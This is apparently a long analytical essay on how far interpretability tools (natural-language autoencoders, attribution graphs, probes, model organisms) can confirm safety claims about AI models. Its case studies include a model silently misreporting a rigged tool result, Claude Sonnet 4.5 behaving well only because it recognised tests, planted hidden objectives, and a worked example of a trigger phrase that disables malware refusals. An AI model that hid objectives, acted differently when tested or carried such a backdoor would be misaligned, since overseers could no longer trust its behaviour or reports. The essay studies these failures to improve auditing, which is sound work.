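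Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how such a test might come about. Researchers could use software to look for changes to a patient's record that would make Deep Patient predict a lower risk of diabetes. If the software returned weight loss combined with an absence of sleep apnea, the researchers might run experiments to find out whether excess weight affects diabetes risk only in people who also have sleep apnea. Zednik and Boelsen call the inference insecure, because Deep Patient could be wrong about the disease, but they think it is useful as a starting point. Their example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this kind of exploration succeeds.

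Sullivan also gives an example of people drawing too strong a conclusion from a possible explanation. Two researchers trained a network to predict from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight, and it was strikingly accurate. They took its accuracy as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. The network's accuracy might have been a reason to investigate the theory, but it was not evidence that the theory was true.

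### Claims about the world and claims about the network

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists cannot learn how a phenomenon works just by training a reliable model of it and explaining that model faithfully. A reliable model predicts the right outcomes, and a faithful explanation describes the model correctly, but neither shows that the phenomenon produces those outcomes in the same way the model does. More reliability or faithfulness would not help, because scientists can measure both without knowing anything about the phenomenon's structure.

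Oh and Jin therefore reject how-actually conclusions that rest on reliability and faithfulness alone. They allow how-possibly conclusions, but only if the explanation also fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or is open to an empirical test. Elsewhere they ask for "external corroboration", which sounds stricter. If being open to a test is enough, an explanation can qualify as a candidate before anyone has tested it.

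Oh and Jin's argument concerns claims about the world, whereas a safety claim is about the network itself. They accept that a circuit explanation is informative about the network. Zednik and Boelsen make a similar distinction. If a bank's scoring model gives an applicant a better score when someone raises the income in the application, then a higher income will improve the score, because the claim is about the model's own output. This might suggest that the gap Oh and Jin describe disappears in safety work.

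It does disappear for explanations that come from running the original network on changed inputs. But a circuit drawn from a replacement model is in much the same position as the scientists' conclusions, because the replacement model stands in for the original network much as the scientists' model stands in for the phenomenon.

Possible mechanisms are much easier to test in a neural network than in medicine or sociology. Researchers took about twenty years to test Schelling's 1971 model against data from real cities, and even then they found only limited support. An interpretability researcher can suppress a feature in the original network and run the prompt again. When testing is this easy, it makes sense to try hypotheses that are quite likely to be wrong.

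### English prompts, Russian answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs in this way, with a separate test for each promising hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld doubt that such a test is available for hidden objectives, but for ordinary faults it can be as simple as a search of the training data.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user wrote entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the word "vodka" was not the cause, because they mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word appeared. They suggested instead that subtle, misleading cues had led the model to fixate on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

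The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages the descriptions named. The descriptions consistently named the language the model would eventually use, well before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA were just making up mentions of foreign languages, it should have named the wrong ones too.

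The descriptions named the language so persistently, often before any plausible cue, that the researchers suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model how to respond. Perhaps someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect small traces of the prompt's original language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data like this.

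This is good evidence that they had found the cause, though retraining the model without the faulty examples would have tested it more directly. The NLA had provided only the theme that the model represented the user as Russian, and the researchers worked out what kind of data could have produced it. Their search would have succeeded even if the description was wrong and the model had no belief about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also doubt that a tool that answers researchers' questions would have led them to the same observation, because they would not have known what to ask. If they had asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, the tool might have answered "yes" based on the question alone.

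During the same audit, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to deception, which is a red flag, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Other descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem and outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

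Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it does not test whether the model intended to deceive. They judged intent from where the references to deception appeared, which is weaker evidence. Still, the descriptions gave them a specific mechanism to check instead of a general suspicion of dishonesty.

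### How often the descriptions are wrong

These successes would mean less if NLAs produced dozens of wrong leads for every good one. To measure errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare each checkable claim with the text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of the claims naming a person or other entity, and 24% of the claims about specific details, such as quotations.

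A likely reason for the difference is that the reconstructor can still rebuild a state close to the original when a description has the right subject but a wrong detail. A wrong subject would move the rebuilt state much further away, so training penalizes the verbalizer more for that error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, as they did in the Russian case.

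They also put more weight on claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. These repetitions are not independent confirmations, because neighbouring states probably share much of their content and an NLA with a fixed bias would repeat its mistakes. This is why it was useful to count the other languages in the Russian case.

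The descriptions became more informative with more training, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this makes it less likely that the reinforcement learning itself encourages made-up claims. The flat rate also means that auditors cannot expect to remove the errors by training for longer. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model is thinking.

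An NLA first learns from summaries written by another model. Other researchers later used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much the NLA's descriptions depend on those summaries. In one experiment, they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. The NLA learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

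False summaries did much more lasting damage. When the researchers asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false, only 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims were true of the text. It still recovered 68% of the variance in the internal states, compared with 70% for a normally trained NLA. This may have been because the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The normal NLA was not very accurate either. Its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

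The researchers trained their NLAs on relatively little data, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than any of them, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The experiments do show that reinforcement learning can remove an irrelevant habit but leave systematic errors. An auditor should therefore consider whether a recurring theme comes from the target model or from the summaries used to train the verbalizer.

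### The cost of false leads

A rough calculation shows when a lead is worth an investigator's limited time. Suppose that checking it takes c days, that the lead is right with probability p, and that a correct lead saves b days of other work. Checking it is worthwhile on average if

p × b > c.

If one lead in ten is right and each check takes half a day, an auditor will spend about five days on checks for every correct lead. That is worthwhile if finding the fault in the coding assistant would otherwise take a month, but not if a keyword search would find it in an hour. Something like the second case occurred in one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing experiments, where automated auditors that could search the right documents found the answer almost immediately. The researchers describe the NLAs as "almost a distraction" from searching the documents.

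NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They produce about 500 tokens of description for each internal state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors of long conversations must therefore choose which passages to examine, usually before they know where the problem is.

A vivid story may stop people from thinking of other explanations, a harm that the formula leaves out. An auditor who reads that the coding assistant "wants to please the grader" might spend a week testing versions of that idea and never look at careless examples in the training data. The published cases cannot show how often this happens, because the lead was useful in most of them. A log of every lead that auditors followed, including the failures, would give a much better estimate of both p and the time lost.

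However, investigators without an NLA also form hypotheses. In the Russian case, the obvious explanation was that "vodka" had triggered the switch, and the NLA's descriptions drew attention away from it. The researchers then ran the champagne test, which could have shown that the vodka explanation was right. Auditors can limit the damage from a vivid hypothesis by choosing tests on which it and its main rival predict different results, and by deciding in advance how long to spend on it. If the hypothesis fails, they have ruled out one explanation of the assistant's behaviour but still need to find the real one.

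## The view that a tested detector does not need a true mechanism

On both views so far, someone should eventually find out whether a proposed mechanism is real. On a third view, a safety claim does not need that step. If a method has identified flawed models in enough well-designed tests, people may rely on it even if nobody knows why it works or the usual explanation is false.

A typical method of this kind is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to sort a model's internal states into groups, such as those recorded while the model lies and while it tells the truth. Its developers may describe it as reading a "deception feature". On this view, the safety claim rests on the probe's error rates, so an incorrect description would not weaken the claim.

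### Reliability without transparency

The general idea is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies this to algorithms, arguing that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. On this view, they do not have to trace how the algorithm computed the output.

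For Durán, reliability is a propensity to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", and high accuracy is only one sign of it. Other signs include whether the system builds in sound scientific concepts and whether other researchers can replicate its results. Durán illustrates the difference between accuracy and reliability with a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photographs. Its accuracy was about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output entitles anyone to believe that a person is a criminal. Researchers can fairly easily manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and facial traits alone do not justify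 the belief.

A reliabilist who wants to use a detector for hidden objectives has to specify the appropriate range of cases. That range must include the models that companies release, whose flaws nobody planted. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure, because a detector that is right about 999 harmless models and wrong about the one dangerous model is 99.9% accurate. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this problem of rare but serious errors, and Durán acknowledges it.

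### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a more practical case. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as finding hidden objectives in future systems. They should then choose a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For hidden objectives, investigators might try to work out what a model organism was trained to pursue.

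The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately and sparsely these tools reconstructed internal states, but learned little about what better scores were useful for. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

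Nanda's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its internal states on two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete idea of how the model recognised tests, but Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough.

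This is a good example, but the 8% can be interpreted in two ways. A footnote to the same post notes that the subtracted vector might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case the researchers induced the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened. The two interpretations imply very different things about Sonnet 4.5, and which is right depends on what the vector does inside the model, so the result relies on a small mechanistic claim. Nanda's team would probably agree, since it accepts a correct prediction about an intervention as a proxy task for understanding. The view that mechanisms don't matter at all is stronger than Nanda's.

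### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older ambition of fully understanding how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a little information that may be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer notices many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a network's workings to give the same advantage when two hypotheses, such as scheming and honest behaviour, predict the same outputs.

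Gao also argues that knowing why alignment methods work is useful for future systems, which will probably be very different from current ones. People who fix broken software by toggling settings until it works have no idea when it will break again. Knowing why an alignment method works makes it easier to judge which changes would break it, and may give some warning before it fails.

Gao admits that the field is far from this goal. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics available, so researchers use weaker metrics and try to tighten them. Results on the weaker metrics have improved. A well-known circuit explanation from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for one simple behaviour. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in new networks that it trained to be readable.

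Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach to anyone whose long-term goal is to guarantee that a model won't behave harmfully. But a commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the approach could guarantee this, because someone who explains one part of a model must also show that no structure elsewhere in it invalidates the explanation. Nanda doubts that any safety method will provide such certainty, but he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would be incredibly helpful.

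Nanda seems right that a method can be useful long before anyone understands a whole network. But Gao's point about future systems still holds, because it does not depend on complete understanding. A success rate describes the tested models, and people who apply it to a different model need some reason to expect the same result.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face this problem whenever they test a substance on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a compound that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but something else might explain the correlation, and deliberately exposing people would be unethical. So researchers had to decide whether humans are more like rats or mice in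 this respect.

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then aware of the fewest differences. A better policy is to check that the same mechanism is at work in both species. But to know that the mechanisms match, researchers would already have to know the mechanism in humans, and then they wouldn't need to study rats. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

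Auditors test a detector on model organisms because they cannot establish directly whether a production model has a hidden objective. A shared mechanism would be one of the few good reasons to expect the detector to work on both kinds of model. But to confirm that the mechanism is shared, an auditor would have to know the mechanism behind the production model's objective, and would therefore have found the objective already.

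Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers compare the two species only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. They can sometimes skip earlier stages, because a difference there would show up later. For aflatoxin, the informative stage was metabolism. Mice, rats and humans all process the compound similarly at first, but in the next phase mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Studies of cells and DNA damage also suggested that rats resemble humans more closely than mice do. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without observing the whole process in a living person.

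### A detector that responds to the planting

A detector could pass its tests and still fail. In a hypothetical case, the company with the coding assistant builds model organisms by training copies of the assistant, each on thousands of documents about a single hidden objective. One organism promotes a particular software library, for example, and another avoids long tasks. The company trains a probe on some of these organisms, then tests it on 20 others whose objectives were not in the probe's training data and on 20 ordinary models. The probe flags all 20 organisms and none of the ordinary models.

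If the true detection rate for organisms of this kind is d, the chance of 20 successes in a row is d²⁰, which is below 5% if d is below 0.86, so the result looks strong. The company then runs the probe on the assistant, and the probe detects nothing.

Suppose, though, that planting an objective shifts the internal state by t + g, where g carries the objective and t is a trace left by narrow training on any topic. The probe multiplies the state by learned weights w and raises a flag if the result is high. Because t and g occur together in every organism, the test cannot distinguish which of them produces the high score. Suppose w·t is large and w·g is close to zero. The assistant acquired its objective, which is to raise its estimate of the grader's score, during months of varied training, so its state contains g without t and the probe does not flag it.

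How much should the company's confidence change when the probe stays silent? Let p be the prior probability that the assistant has a hidden objective and m the probability that the probe misses one. If false alarms never occur, the probability of an objective after a silent result is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With p at 10% and m at 14%, the highest miss rate consistent with the test, the probability falls to about 1.5%. If the probe responds only to planting, m is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. An auditor who thinks these two cases equally likely should put the probability at about 6%. Testing 300 organisms of the same kind, with no misses, would reduce the highest plausible miss rate to 1% but lower the auditor's probability only to about 5.3%. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the result carries over, which more tests of the same kind do not address.

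Real model organisms can carry traces like this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 of them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each organism and the model it was finetuned from on random web text, averaged the difference between their internal states over the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, although the web text was unrelated. A language-model investigator with this information correctly identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, so the 91% success rate might not hold for a flaw that arose during chat training.

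### What partial knowledge could expose

The company could discover the problem without understanding the whole assistant. It could edit an organism's internal state to remove the direction that the probe reads, then check whether the organism still promotes its software library. If it does, the probe is reading something the organism doesn't need to pursue its objective. This tests one link in the mechanism, in a model whose objective the company already knows, so it avoids the extrapolator's circle.

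The company would have to choose the right behaviour to measure. When Minder and colleagues replaced the trace with the corresponding part of the original model's state, their model organisms became worse at predicting the documents they had been trained on. The trace therefore had a causal effect, but an auditor who measured only that effect might wrongly conclude that the probe reads the objective.

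Steel's method also suggests comparing how the flaws arose. The company does not know the assistant's objectives, but it knows how it trained the assistant, and that training never included thousands of documents on a single topic. Narrow training is the most obvious difference between the organisms and the assistant, so the company should check whether the probe depends on it.

Passing these checks would make the result more likely to carry over but would not guarantee it. The probe might detect a real cause of every planted objective and still miss an objective that arose naturally and works differently. Wiblin raised a similar worry with Nanda, that a new model's deception might have a different signature from the one researchers learned to recognise in older models.

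### Whether varied test models would be enough

Someone who holds the third view can reply that better tests would have caught the mistake without any study of mechanisms. The company could train copies of the assistant just as narrowly on harmless recipes. The probe would flag these copies, and the false alarms would show that the probe responds to narrow training. The company could also plant objectives in other ways. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training documents, their investigator could no longer reliably identify the objective. *AuditBench* (2026) already compares auditing tools across different planted behaviours and training configurations.

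This is a good reply, and there is evidence that the planting method matters. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) used a different method to retrain 80 published organisms to follow the same hidden decision rules. The published versions had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The retrained versions were closer to the original on both counts. Organisms whose general abilities improved more also tended to improve more on rule recovery with the *logit lens*, a simple tool that translates internal states into likely next words, which suggests that an artificial organism can also make a tool look worse than it is.

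But varying the training can introduce new artefacts. Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the organism still learns its objective. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because some organisms trained this way had worse chat quality and less natural reasoning. The two groups mixed in different kinds of data, so their results are compatible, but together they mean that a company cannot remove every artefact by following one recipe.

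Testers also have to decide what to vary. The recipe test is obvious once somebody suspects that narrow training leaves a trace, which Minder and colleagues showed by looking inside models. A team that didn't know this might vary the objectives, as the company did, and keep the training method fixed. Studying mechanisms and varying the tests work best together, because even a rough account of what a detector responds to can help testers choose models that could fool it.

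Somebody will have planted every flaw in the company's organisms, however much the company varies them. Flaws that arose in ordinary training would be better test cases, and Google DeepMind proposes using some, such as a model that lies when asked whether it faked its tests. But researchers must first find these cases by some other means, so a detector's success on them is weaker evidence that it can find the flaws every other method has missed, which are the ones an auditor most needs it to find.

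## Whether a circuit explanation can be confirmed in the original model

A rule that auditors must confirm a circuit before relying on it is only useful if they can confirm one. "Confirmed" could mean several things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The explanation might reproduce the network's outputs, or its internal states as well. Changing a part might have the effect the explanation predicts. The circuit might prove necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and hold on new prompts. The hardest standard is to show that no rival explanation fits equally well. The best-known circuits have much more evidence of some kinds than of others.

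### Matching outputs and internal states

Matching outputs is weak evidence because different mechanisms can give the same answer, as Hodgkin and Huxley warned about their own equations. Replacement models do not yet match outputs reliably. The best one for the 18-layer network matched the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this is a hard test, since an error at any layer can spoil the result. The replacement model works from its own intermediate states, so early errors carry into later layers.

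Researchers can also compare the two networks layer by layer. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer network had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. An imitation that nearly reproduces the intermediate results at every layer has fewer other ways to compute the answer, but it could still compute the answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original, and the difference would then appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

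A transcoder can do very badly on strange inputs. In one example, a user asks for malware in scrambled words and erratic capitals, and the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words in the attribution graph is an error term, so nobody can trace what led to the refusal. Auditors will often want to examine inputs like this.

Two replacement models can also imitate the same network but show different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer network the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one left out. If the original network does this too, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism,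 even though cross-layer transcoders generally reconstruct the network's states better.

### Changing a part and predicting the effect

Interventions are stronger evidence because the original network produces the result. For example, when researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it output "Sacramento". The strength of this evidence depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. If researchers suppress A, B will almost certainly fall, so they only test the prediction meaningfully if they also check C and the word's probability.

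Ameisen and colleagues tested the arrows more systematically on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly and 0 would mean its ranking was no guide. A strong arrow therefore usually represents a real effect, but an auditor would still need to test any arrow their conclusion depends on.

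Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged most. They suspect that the replacement model's frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

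Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct the network's states better. A team could therefore reduce reconstruction error without getting a more faithful account of the mechanism.

These results look worse than the published case studies, probably because the tests in the case studies are easier to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the layer where the intervention works best. More detailed predictions sometimes fail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that one pathway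 handles the last digit, but not this explanation of how the pathway goes wrong.

Some interventions also work only when researchers activate features far more strongly than normal. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only above about four times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that researchers have to overcompensate because the features capture only part of each mechanism. That may be right, but an experiment at six times normal strength can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. It would then show what the features could do rather than what they ordinarily do. For much the same reason, Craver's checklist includes whether a part exists outside contrived laboratory conditions.

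### Changing a planned rhyme

The experiments on rhyme show how much a partly successful intervention can establish. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they steered at one token after another, only steering at the line break changed the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line could end in "habit".

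They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. This would be hard to explain if the features were only a by-product. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not have planned ahead in the other half, or the transcoder may not have learned the right features.

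In the mouse experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description of the same line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With Δ as the difference between the states rebuilt from the two texts, they changed the model's state h to

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

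A 50% success rate is much better than chance, because the model had thousands of words to choose from and "mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it". The state at the line break clearly affects the ending. But a strong push towards words about mice might produce the same ending whether or not the model had been planning "rabbit". The failures are also ambiguous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. All of these are compatible with a real plan that the NLA captures only in part, but an inaccurate description could cause the same failures.

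### Making the tests harder to pass

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, designed their interventions to reduce wishful interpretation. They traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a written prompt over several steps. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, keeping a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. During the interventions, parts of the network outside the graphs ran normally, and the researchers judged the effect on the finished image. In ten of the experiments, annotators compared the original and altered images without knowing which was which.

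Mazur and colleagues tried to correct a *colour prior*, the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour regardless of the prompt. They compared several ways of choosing which features to change, with the same budget for each. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. The graph's arrows must therefore contain some causal information that co-occurrence alone does not. However, each graph explains only one feature at one layer, position and step, which is far less than the whole image.

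A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. A feature's downstream connections predicted whether changing the feature would steer the model's behaviour.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour remains when researchers switch off the rest of the network, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they switch off the circuit. Both results depend on how the researchers switch a part off. They might set its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, and each choice gives the remaining parts different inputs.

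These choices can change whether a circuit is judged faithful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a 2024 post, identifies six ways in which such experiments vary, tests the variations on three published circuits, and finds that the faithfulness scores depend heavily on them. Two of the circuits were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported, including the well-known circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence. The post argues that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" therefore means little without the method used to measure it.

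Necessity can also be too strict a test. On the Dallas prompt, the model reaches its answer through Texas and by a shortcut at the same time, so removing either route might leave the answer unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues make this point about parallel mechanisms, and add that initially inactive parts can respond to a change and dampen its effect. An auditor should not dismiss a cause just because the behaviour survives without it. But engineers need to know about the second route, because a repair that removes only the first may not work.

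Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure sufficiency for the simplified diagrams that most people read. These diagrams omit parts that are essential but boring, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. On one acronym prompt, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. A person can follow 27 nodes, so people are most likely to treat the least complete version as the explanation.

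### New prompts

The quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight shows how often they learned something from a graph, not how often experiments confirmed it. They ran their validation experiments only after choosing the cases that interested them. Neither of the two circuit-tracing papers reports how often interventions would confirm a graph's main claims on a random set of prompts, which is the number an auditor would most want.

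Many of the failures occur because attention is frozen. When a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows a feature that marks B as the correct option. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

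A circuit found on one prompt is also hard to apply to another, because features can be very narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues compared the model's circuits for antonyms in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Researchers who report the same circuit on several prompts may therefore be describing partly different sets of features with similar labels.

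Some explanations carry over well to other contexts. In the problem 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the model could predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The researchers had not designed the explanation to cover citations, so this is some of the best evidence available that a feature does what its label describes.

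### Several explanations that fit perfectly

A successful test of one explanation does not show how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

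Researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and found 85 such circuits, all with perfect accuracy. They then interpreted the neurons in the circuits as logic gates, and found 25 different interpretations that matched the neurons' activity exactly.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. They tried two ways of computing XOR from inputs A and B:

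(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it by different steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, the OR step in the first formula gives 1, whereas both bracketed steps in the second give 0. To test an algorithm, the researchers took an intermediate value from its run on one input and inserted it into its run on another. They then made the corresponding change to the network's neurons and checked whether the algorithm and the network still agreed. Both algorithms passed, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with no errors. A perfect score on these interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

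Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different computations or locations. So these explanations do not just describe the same thing at different levels, as descriptions of an organ and its cells do.

Some of the variety may be real redundancy, since a network can use several overlapping circuits that are each sufficient. The researchers could also search every set of neurons for a match after choosing an algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which left fewer chances for a lucky fit. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in large language models, so it is unknown whether these models allow as many rival explanations. They have far more parts in which a spurious match could occur, but the same parts must also serve many other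 tasks, which could rule out some interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the problem of multiple valid explanations. The pragmatic one is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network well enough. People who think understanding requires a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to satisfy several complementary ones. The pragmatic response seems right for safety work, since a release committee cares about what the assistant will do, not which of two equivalent formulas it computes. But while the two XOR formulas agree on every possible pair of inputs, explanations of a language model can only be compared on the prompts that somebody has tried.

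### Two circuits that differ on a trigger

Suppose that the coding assistant refuses every request for malware during testing. Let h be 1 when it detects a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Let t be 1 when the prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The assistant refuses when its refusal score r is above zero, and two explanations of the score are

r = 3h − 1 (plain refusal)

r = 3h − 5t − 1 (refusal with a trigger).

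| Prompt | h | t | Plain refusal | Refusal with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | −1, helps | −1, helps |
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 | 2, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Harmful request with the phrase | 1 | 1 | 2, refuses | −3, helps |

If no test prompt contains the phrase, the two explanations predict the same outputs, and both predict that suppressing h will stop the refusals. On these prompts, h is necessary and sufficient for refusal, and this will hold for any number of new prompts that lack the phrase. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 random test prompts will.

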